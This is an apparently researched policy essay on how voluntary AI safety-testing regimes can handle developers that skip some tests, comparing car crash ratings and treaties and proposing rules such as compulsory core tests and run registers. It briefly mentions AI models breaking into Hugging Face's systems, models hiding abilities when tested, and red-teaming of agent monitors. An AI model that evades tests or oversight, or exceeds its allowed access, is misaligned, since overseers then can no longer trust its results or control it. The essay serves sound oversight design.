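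Most carmakers now cooperate, and many pay for tests of their own cars, because buyers care about the star ratings. When the first results came out in 1997, though, carmakers complained that the standards were so severe that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, then the highest rating. A Volvo earned four stars about five months later, which made the complaint easier to dismiss.

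Euro NCAP also limits how much carmakers can influence the result. It rates a car with only its standard safety equipment, so a maker can't gain extra stars from expensive options that few buyers choose. In some pedestrian tests, the maker supplies predicted results for many points on the front of the car. Euro NCAP then tests a random sample of those points and adjusts the whole score according to how accurate the predictions were. This lets Euro NCAP use the maker's data without trusting it completely.

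Coverage is still incomplete. Crash tests destroy cars and cost a lot, so Euro NCAP has to choose which models to test, and low-volume or expensive cars may have no rating. A missing rating may therefore reflect Euro NCAP's budget rather than the maker's reluctance to be tested.

Whether outsiders can do the same for an AI model depends mostly on how its developer has released it:

| How the model is available | Can outsiders test it without the developer's help? | What they may miss |
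|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | Yes, on their own computers | Very little about the model, but customers may use it with different safeguards |
| Anyone can pay to use it online | Partly | What it would do without its safeguards, and whether the developer later changes it |
| Only selected partners can use it | Only with a partner's help, which the terms may forbid | Nearly everything |
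| Only the developer's staff can use it | No | Everything |

Open-weight models, such as the two in the third joint exercise's hacking tests, are the AI models most similar to cars. Evaluators can even remove some of these models' safeguards, as criminals might, and so learn more than the developer chose to reveal.

Online models are harder to test independently. A tester can buy access like any customer, but the developer receives the questions, can often work out who is asking, and may forbid certain tests in its terms of use. The developer can also close the account halfway through a test or quietly update the model the next day, whereas a carmaker can't take back a car that Euro NCAP has bought.

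Buying a product to test it doesn't work for the AI models that most need testing before release. Euro NCAP can usually wait until a car goes on sale, because a badly designed car doesn't hurt anyone until people drive it. An unreleased AI model can be dangerous if thieves steal it, staff misuse it, or it acts on its own inside the company. While only selected partners had Claude Mythos, outsiders needed Anthropic's permission or a partner's help to test it.

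## Does partial participation weaken the whole regime?

Partial participation can weaken the regime, mainly if developers get credit for tests they skipped, or if those taking the hard tests stop because others aren't taking them. A regime with gaps is still usually better than no regime. Whether it is worse than a strict regime depends largely on whether enough developers would join the strict one.

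### Credit for being tested

Critics of voluntary testing worry that a developer can gain a reputation for being tested while skipping the tests that matter. The six companies that signed the White House accord can say that outsiders check their safety controls, although the accord requires no particular test. A customer who hears that a developer passed an independent audit may wrongly assume that someone tested its model for deception.

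Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, argues in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what testers find. She fears that without these, testing could become a "checkbox exercise". In Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI welcomes what companies now disclose but objects that disclosure depends only on their goodwill.

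If the critics are right, a partial regime could leave some people worse off than no regime. A hospital may watch a model less closely if it has heard about an audit than if it knows nobody has tested the model.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* gives a reason to take the companies' promises more seriously. The Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its promises, because the companies made them publicly. If a model caused harm, the audits could also help courts tell negligence from an honest accident. But this doesn't help with tests that no company promised.

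Supporters of partial participation also argue that some evidence is better than none. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that test results are among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue some long-term goal. Evaluators would have learned less if they had refused to test any models until every developer accepted every test.

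This argument is convincing for evaluators, who know what they tested. It is weaker for the public, because many people aren't suspicious enough when a result is missing, as the laboratory experiment on disclosure showed.

### Evaluators who depend on access

A developer that can skip any test can also drop any evaluator. Critics fear that evaluators will therefore ask for less than they need, so that developers keep inviting them.

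*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. These companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. Researchers who probe a model without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

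The companies' own safety policies let them decide when to allow outside evaluations. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising such evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI only 25% for having outsiders repeat its tests, because OpenAI decides whether that happens.

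Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. During a test, a company may update the model or swap in a weaker one when its computers are overloaded, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An evaluator with little bargaining power can hardly insist on restarting the test.

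METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship". Personal ties also matter in such a small field. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a serious incident at OpenAI is married to a researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said the researcher joined the board after the investigation ended.

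All this gives evaluators a motive to be accommodating, but their published work suggests that they often resist it. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had given it less time than agreed. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report after reading five passages that were missing from the public version and getting answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review, so an evaluator without legal power can apparently still prompt corrections.

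Published reports can't settle this, though, because they don't show which tests an evaluator chose not to request. Compulsory testing would remove evaluators' fear of losing access, but it wouldn't guarantee their independence. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a badly designed mandate could still let the industry capture its overseers.

### Who pays for the hard tests

Developers that take every test carry a burden that partial members avoid. A simple model shows when this is likely to matter. Suppose that whenever one of five developers takes a test, each of the five gets a benefit of 1, perhaps because customers and governments trust the industry more. An easy test puts a burden of 0.5 on the developer that takes it, and a hard test puts a burden of 3.

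A developer choosing for itself compares its own benefit of 1 with its own cost. It takes the easy test and skips the hard one. All five do the same, so each ends up with:

5 × 1 − 0.5 = 4.5

If all five also took the hard test, each would gain another 5 and give up another 3, raising its total to 6.5. But a developer that took the hard test alone would end up 2 worse off.

A regime could try to solve this with a bundle that starts only if all five developers accept both tests. If the bundle fails, nobody tests anything and everyone gets nothing. If p is the chance that it forms, the bundle is the better bet when:

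6.5 × p > 4.5, or p > 69%

An organiser who thinks the bundle has a 60% chance should therefore let developers choose their tests.

This threshold depends heavily on what happens after a failure. If the developers could go back to the easy test, they would lose only time when a bundle failed, and the attempt would be worthwhile even at a low chance of success. But with that option, they would also lose less by refusing the bundle. Suppose the hard test placed a burden of 6 on Developer E instead of 3. E would then get 3.5 from the bundle, which is more than nothing but less than the 4.5 it gets from easy tests. E would accept the bundle only if it believed that refusing would end all testing.

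E has good reason to doubt that. Even if all five have the same costs again, the other four do better by going ahead with the hard test than by abandoning it:

| Developers taking the hard test | Net benefit to each of them | Net benefit to each that skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | – |
| 4 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | – | 4.5 |

Every developer would most like to be the only one that skips the hard test. One absence does limited damage, since the group still gets 8 of the 10 points that full participation would add. If two skip, the remaining three gain nothing from the test. If three skip, the last two lose by taking it and will probably stop.

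The model includes only the developers' interests. If each developer's hard test also brought the public a benefit of 10, and the easy test brought none, the bundle would be worth trying at any chance above 27%. The model assumes that every test is sound and that nobody mistakes an easy test for a hard one. It has only one round, so developers can't build trust or punish each other later.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, described a similar problem on a larger scale. They wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that could follow from automating AI research. A White House official was unsympathetic, telling Curi that companies that consider the situation so dire "have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

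Both may be right, because a developer can act alone and still put itself at a serious disadvantage. But slowing research for months would set a developer back far more than waiting a few weeks for a test, so the statement is only indirect evidence that a developer would fall too far behind if it tested thoroughly and its rivals didn't.

### What treaties suggest

Governments face a similar problem with treaties, because no world authority can force a country to join one or obey it. Countries nevertheless keep most of the treaties they sign, and some scholars concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that most treaties require little more than countries would have done anyway.

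Critics fear that the easiest tests will become the norm. If everyone in a testing regime takes every test, the regime may have chosen tests that nobody minds taking. Similarly, a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras might go to their concerts, hear few mistakes, and decide that rehearsals are unnecessary, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

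Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes countries act very differently from how they would without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting, so they need harsher punishments. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

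Until 1978, an international regime set a limit on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were roughly three to thirty times the limit. The regime then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and nearly all owners complied. Detention may not be the only reason they complied, because missing equipment is also easier to detect than a discharge at sea.

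Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with undemanding agreements. They also think new technology, prices and ideas have done more to advance cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. In the five-developer model, every developer would choose to take a hard test if its cost fell below 1, so the test would need no enforcement.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies agreements that no outside party can enforce. Both of its models indicate that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. AI agreements have an advantage because only a few developers build the most capable models, but the table above shows that free riding can occur even among five.

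Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that threats to punish free riders are often empty because carrying them out also hurts the countries that made them. A to D would similarly hurt themselves by abandoning the hard test because E is absent. Cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the most, because those cases need the harshest punishments. Barrett adds that a treaty can include every relevant country and still be weak if each one promises too little. A participation table with no gaps could hide the same weakness.

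The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, deterred countries from staying out by threatening to restrict trade with them. Barrett considers the threat credible because members worried that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. But scholars disagree about how much the treaty achieved. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that it mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

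Some scholars conclude that a demanding agreement should start with a few committed members. In the usual argument, countries vote on one pollution limit for everybody. If eleven countries vote, the middle country, the sixth cleanest, will get the limit it prefers. If only the five cleanest join, the third cleanest will decide, and the limit will be stricter.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this trade-off can disappear if each country may accept a different limit. In his five-country example, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One of the first four proposes the terms:

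| Emissions | All five countries join | The fifth country is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the next three | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth country | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The fifth country makes a smaller proportional cut than the others, but including it still lowers total pollution. It also lets the proposer ask more of the other three, because they benefit from the fifth country's cut. By the same reasoning, letting Developer E take only the biology and hacking tests doesn't have to reduce what the regime requires of Developers A to D.

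But Gilligan assumes that the treaty starts only if every invited country accepts, and that members punish cheating. If the treaty could start without full acceptance, the fifth country would prefer to stay out while the other four cut their emissions. An AI regime that goes ahead without E gives E the same option.

Developers' scores are also hard to compare unless the developers took the same test, whereas pollution cuts add up even if every country cuts by a different amount. Gilligan acknowledges that the purpose of some agreements is to set a single common policy, and this is partly true of pooled tests. A regime might therefore do less harm by letting E skip a test than by letting everyone take a different version of it.

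Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out another drawback of setting different terms for each member, which is that tailored agreements take more negotiating. A single agreement takes less, but it offers every country the same terms whatever its costs. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, suggested separate but linked agreements on different parts of the climate problem. For AI, this could mean one agreement for each kind of test, so that a dispute over testing for deception wouldn't hold up testing for hacking.

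The trade-off between breadth and depth may also change over time. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups reach shallower first trade agreements because their members want different things, but expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. Most AI testing regimes are still at the first stage. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a small group of members can grow over time, and narrow, deep agreements outlast broad, shallow ones. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the idea of such a dilemma too simple because depth has several dimensions. A testing regime could, for example, be strict about reporting but lenient about which tests members take.

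### Whether early tests lead to harder ones

Supporters of partial participation expect that strict terms would keep important developers out and that modest tests would build methods and trust. Meta refused to sign the EU code but signed the less demanding White House accord, which fits the first claim.

The best evidence on trust comes from evaluators who have worked inside companies. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

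These assessments were narrow. At OpenAI, the evaluators couldn't question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But in September the chief executives of both companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic has since given to METR.

This looks like trust growing with practice, though Kalkar and colleagues attribute the September promises to public and political pressure, which had grown after a series of incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI were also unusually willing to accept outside testing from the start, so their progress is weak evidence of what a reluctant developer would do.

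Critics expect developers and politicians to treat modest tests as a substitute for harder ones. Recent American laws offer mixed evidence for this. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate qualified evaluators, but Kalkar and colleagues note that it doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large developers of advanced models to have yearly outside audits from 2028. Those audits check whether developers comply with a law that has each of them publish its own approach to catastrophic risks, so they may not lead to a common test.

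Some voluntary participants now want compulsory testing. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress that would require outside assessments. Kalkar and colleagues say these would take place every six months. OpenAI's support is encouraging for those who see voluntary testing as a first step. It also fits the five-developer model, because a company that already pays for testing gains if its rivals have to pay too.

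Another argument for lenient terms is that AI changes quickly. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete. A regime can keep up by updating its tests often, without letting members skip them.

### The facts on which the two sides disagree

The two sides make different guesses about how reluctant developers would respond to strict terms. If Meta would take a deception test rather than be left out, a lenient regime gives up that test unnecessarily. But if strict terms would make Meta leave, leniency preserves whatever tests it does take. Meta refused to sign the EU code, which suggests that it might leave, but its stated objections weren't to any particular test.

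They also disagree about whether other members will follow E if it skips the deception test. If A to D keep taking the test, the regime loses little more than E's results, but if they skip it too, the regime loses the test. The current AI arrangements are too new to show which is more likely, and members' decisions will probably depend on whether E wins customers by skipping.

Supporters assume that developers will accept hard tests more readily as evaluators gain experience. Practice should make some tests cheaper, but Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. If good tests rise in cost faster than evaluators improve, developers will have more reason to stay with the easy ones.

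Another disagreement is about how the benefits of testing add up. The five-developer model assumes that each developer's participation adds the same benefit, so four participants provide four-fifths of the total. But if a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, testing the models of only four of the five developers might achieve very little.

Suppose the hard test brings each developer a benefit of 5 if all five take it, and nothing otherwise. If E skips it, A to D each lose 3 by taking the test, get no benefit, and end up with 1.5. E's absence does far more damage than before, but E also has more reason to take part, because it now gets 6.5 by joining the others and only 4.5 by staying out. The main obstacle is trust, since E would lose 3 by taking the test if any of the others skipped it.

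## Which rules let a regime accept partial members?

A regime can safely accept partial members if they all take the tests for the most serious dangers, choose their other tests before they know how their models will perform, and publicly disclose which tests they skip. No current proposal appears to include all three rules. The Great American AI Act, a draft US law, probably comes closest.

### A compulsory core with optional tests

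If every test is optional, all the members may skip the hard ones. A regime can prevent this for a few tests by making them a compulsory core. In the five-developer example, the custodian could require the biology and hacking tests and leave the autonomy and deception tests optional. Developer E, which took only the two required tests, would then be a member in good standing.

The core should cover dangers that customers can't protect the public against, such as a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen. There is also a good case for including deception, because a model that hides its abilities when it detects a test could look safer on biology and hacking tests than it is.

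A demanding core may drive members away, which is its main drawback. If adding the deception test made E leave, the regime would lose E's other two results. Members can also weaken the core by lobbying for easy tests, or by submitting a less capable model than the one they release. The custodian should therefore choose the core tests itself and repeat some of them on the released model.

### Committing before the result is known

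Developers that can try tests privately before deciding which to take will tend to decline the ones they would fail. Members could instead choose their tests before they have a model to test. In January, for instance, member E might sign up for the biology and hacking tests for every model it starts training that year. By contrast, the 2025 arrangement with Scale AI let developers see their results before deciding whether to share them with the government.

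Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar rule for evaluators. Before testing begins, the evaluator would record the question, the model version and the methods, and would have to justify any later change. Its report would separate the planned tests from those added later. This would make it harder to drop a test quietly after a bad result, but it wouldn't stop a developer from declining the whole evaluation.

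A developer that commits early may be bound to a test that turns out to be flawed. The custodian could excuse every member from such a test, but it shouldn't let one member excuse itself. Developers can also guess how their next model will do from how the last one did, so a developer whose current model often deceives people has a reason to decline next year's deception test. Longer commitments would make guessing harder, though fewer developers would sign them.

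### A register of all runs

A developer that has committed to a test can still take it ten times and report the best score. The custodian can keep a register, listing each run before it starts and adding the result afterwards, much as medical researchers register trials. Readers can then see how many runs the developer made and allow for luck in the best score.

The custodian can easily register pooled tests because it runs them. It can't see what developers do in-house, so E could write an imitation of the deception test and practise on that. Keeping the pooled questions secret makes an imitation less accurate. An embedded evaluator could also check E's internal records, if E allows it.

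Requiring developers to publish every in-house run would probably be a mistake, because it might make them search less hard for dangerous behaviour, as the economic models of hidden testing suggest. A reasonable compromise is for developers to publish all runs of the pooled tests and let an auditor inspect a sample of their other runs.

### A public participation table

Readers may not notice a missing score unless a participation table lists who took which test. The table takes almost no work to make. It can embarrass a developer that had a good reason to skip a test, so it should include the reason and the date of the decision.

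A developer can fill its row in the table without revealing much, by submitting a weak model or allowing only a few days of testing. Each cell should therefore give the model version, the length of the test and which safeguards were on. The table will still omit any model the developer doesn't declare.

### Notice of withdrawal

The German bank Helaba withdrew from the 2011 stress test once it knew it would fail. A notice period would prevent this. If members had to give six months' notice, and the custodian published the result of every test that began before they left, E could still resign but not in time to hide a bad score.

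Developers may hesitate to join a regime that requires long notice before they can leave. They can reportedly withdraw from their agreements with CAISI at any time, which may be one reason they signed. A developer could also evade the notice requirement by giving notice every year and cancelling it whenever its results are good. To prevent that, the regime could make notice final and require a wait before rejoining.

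### Safety claims limited to the tests taken

E could advertise that it "takes part in independent safety testing" although nobody had tested its model for deception. Under this rule, E could mention the regime only if it also named the tests it had skipped. Nuclear inspectors already limit their conclusions in this way.

Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to one version of a system and a defined use, so a developer couldn't apply it to its whole brand or to an updated model. They would also let evaluators conclude that the evidence is insufficient, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding access. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada similarly advises evaluators to state the contexts to which their results apply. For example, a test that imitates ordinary users may reveal little about what a malicious expert could do.

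This rule imposes little burden, but the custodian can't enforce it against journalists or investors who shorten a careful statement. The custodian can at least control the use of its name and logo.

### Outside testing of released models

A developer that never joins isn't bound by any of these rules. Once its model is public, the custodian can often test it anyway, as Euro NCAP does with cars. The custodian can also do this when a member skips a test. If E expected the custodian to publish a deception score within a month of release, skipping the official test would gain E at most a month without a published score.

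The custodian has to pay for these tests, and the developer of an online model can obstruct them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites calls for a "safe harbour", or protection for researchers who probe models without an invitation. Even with that protection, the custodian couldn't test a model that only the developer's staff can use.

### What an outsider learns about Developer E

Suppose there are 1,000 developers like E. Of these, 400 skip the deception test for reasons unrelated to how their models would do, such as cost. The other 600 want a good score to advertise. Half of the models in each group would fail the test.

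With no rules, the 600 developers take the test privately, and only the 300 whose models pass publish their results. The other 700 developers publish nothing, and 500 of their models would fail.

Suppose the regime has only a participation table, and half of the 600 developers try a similar test in-house first. The 150 that do badly then skip the official test. The other 300 go straight to the custodian, where 150 fail and withdraw, and the table records those withdrawals. It also lists 550 developers as having skipped the test, and 350 of their models would fail it.

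With advance commitment and a register, all 600 developers must decide whether to take the test before they have a model to try. The public sees 300 passes and 300 failures. Only 400 developers skip the test, and 200 of their models would fail it.

| | No rules | Participation table alone | Advance commitment and a register |
|---|---|---|---|
| What E's missing deception score could mean | E never took the test, or took it and hid the result | E skipped the official test, perhaps after an in-house trial | E declined before it had a model to try |
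| Chance that E's model would fail | 71% | 64% | 50% |
| Whether E's biology and hacking scores are the best of many runs | Unknown | Unknown | Visible in the register |
| Failures that the public can identify among the 1,000 | 0 | 150 | 300 |

E declined in advance in all three cases, but it can prove this only under the strictest rules. That proof shows that E didn't hide a bad result, but not that its model is honest. Readers would still give the model a 50% chance of failure, as they would any untested model, so a customer who needs an honest one should still wait for a test.

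The example assumes that the same 600 developers would take the test under stricter rules. If 100 of those with failing models expected to fail and declined, 500 developers would skip the test, and 60% of their models would fail if tested. Commitment would still reveal more failures than the table alone.

### How far current proposals go

The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, mainly helps limit safety claims. The Forum's founding members include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). SecureBio applies AEF-1 by disclosing which versions of a model it could use and stating publicly if its access was insufficient. Developers can have confidential information redacted, but not to conceal a poor result.

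AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and assumes that the evaluator has access, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out. An evaluator can fully comply with it even if the developer declines every other test.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require outside audits of large developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and twice a year after that. Failing to do so could cost them up to $1 million a day.

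The draft doesn't specify a common test, although regulators could prescribe methods. Each large developer would publish its own framework for assessing catastrophic risks, which is a little like an advance commitment. If a developer made a significant change to its framework, such as dropping a deception test, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

When a developer released a model, it would also have to publish every catastrophic risk assessment it had done under its framework, with the results. These reports would be close to a register, and outsiders could use them to build a rough participation table. But the reports could leave out experiments done outside the framework, and they wouldn't cover models the developer never released. Auditors would tell CAISI about limits on their access, while the public would get only summaries of findings across developers.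 CAISI would also evaluate foreign competitors' systems, which is a form of outside testing.

The draft's two authors have since divided it. On 23 July its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, the bill that OpenAI supports. It includes transparency reports as well as audits, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the draft, hoped for a hearing in November and said the House could vote on a recombined package in December.

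*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes broader rules. It outlines five principles for legislation, including compulsory testing by a government agency or a third party it approves. Authorities could block a model's release or internal use if the risk were unacceptable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would also have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, which would help with models that a participation table misses.

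These principles are an early outline, and much depends on the details. The blogger thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that a law could specify them well enough to stop a reluctant company from gaming them. Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and has another as its own policy. A compulsory core of named tests would be harder to game than a report, because the developer wouldn't choose the questions.

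The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) has narrower aims. It criticises the June executive order for letting the NSA director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors because they don't depend on developers' money. It also calls on NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get models early.

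These are recommendations, and participation under the order is still voluntary. Outside assessors could make the classified hacking test more credible, but a developer could still decline to take it. Criteria for trusted partners would help the companies that receive models early more than they would help the public interpret a skipped test.

### What could make skipping costly

In the five-developer model, a developer that skips the hard test avoids a burden of 3 and gives up a benefit of 1. It will therefore take the test only if skipping brings a further loss of more than 2. For a developer whose burden is 6, the further loss must be more than 5.

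Government purchasing could supply some of this pressure. If a government bought models only from developers that had taken the deception test, E would have to weigh the test against lost sales. This works best when the government is a large customer and can do without E's model. But officials could also use the requirement as leverage in unrelated disputes, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that a realistic worry. Publishing the conditions in advance and applying them to every supplier would reduce the risk.

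Courts could also reward testing. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pilot programme in Connecticut under which companies that pass an approved evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Amodei argues that following AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care. The two positions are compatible if a test result counts as evidence without settling the case. The result should count as evidence only about the risk tested, so E's biology result wouldn't help it in a lawsuit over deception.

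Liability can also discourage testing, because a bad result gives a victim's lawyers proof that the developer knew about the danger. Courts could counter this by treating a developer's unexplained refusal to take a standard test as evidence of carelessness.

An insurer could charge more for an untested model. Suppose it expects a tested model to have a 1% chance each year of causing a loss as large as the policy covers, and an untested one a 2% chance. On $500 million of cover, testing would reduce the premium by $5 million a year, which would justify a $3 million test. On $100 million of cover, it would reduce the premium by only $1 million, and the developer would save money by skipping the test. Insurance is therefore a weak incentive to test for the worst dangers, where the harm could exceed any policy and bankrupt the developer.

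### Small and open-weight developers

This pressure could shut out small developers. A $2 million test would take 0.02% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% at one that earns $20 million. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raises a related objection to Amodei's plan. He argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let the incumbents write those rules and "close the club".

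The Great American draft deals with this partly by exempting smaller companies. It requires audits starting at $500 million in revenue and reports starting at $50 million. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would be exempt from both requirements, even if it had trained one of the world's most capable models.

It seems better to pay for small developers' tests than to exempt these developers from testing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pool money in an assessment fund. A custodian could use such a fund to run the core tests on any sufficiently capable model, whatever its developer earns. Cost would then be a less convincing excuse for skipping the tests.

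Open-weight developers need somewhat different rules. They may earn nothing from people who download their models, so purchasing rules and insurance premiums may have little effect on them. They also can't recall a model after release, which makes it more important to test for the worst dangers beforehand. Once released, their models are the easiest to test without the developer's help. A regime could ask them to take only the core tests before release and run the optional ones itself afterwards.

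*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests two criteria for policy on automated AI research that are also useful here. A policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and it shouldn't concentrate power in a few. A regime that lets E skip tests for free fails the first criterion, because A to D bear costs that E avoids. A regime that lets A to D choose tests only they can afford fails the second.
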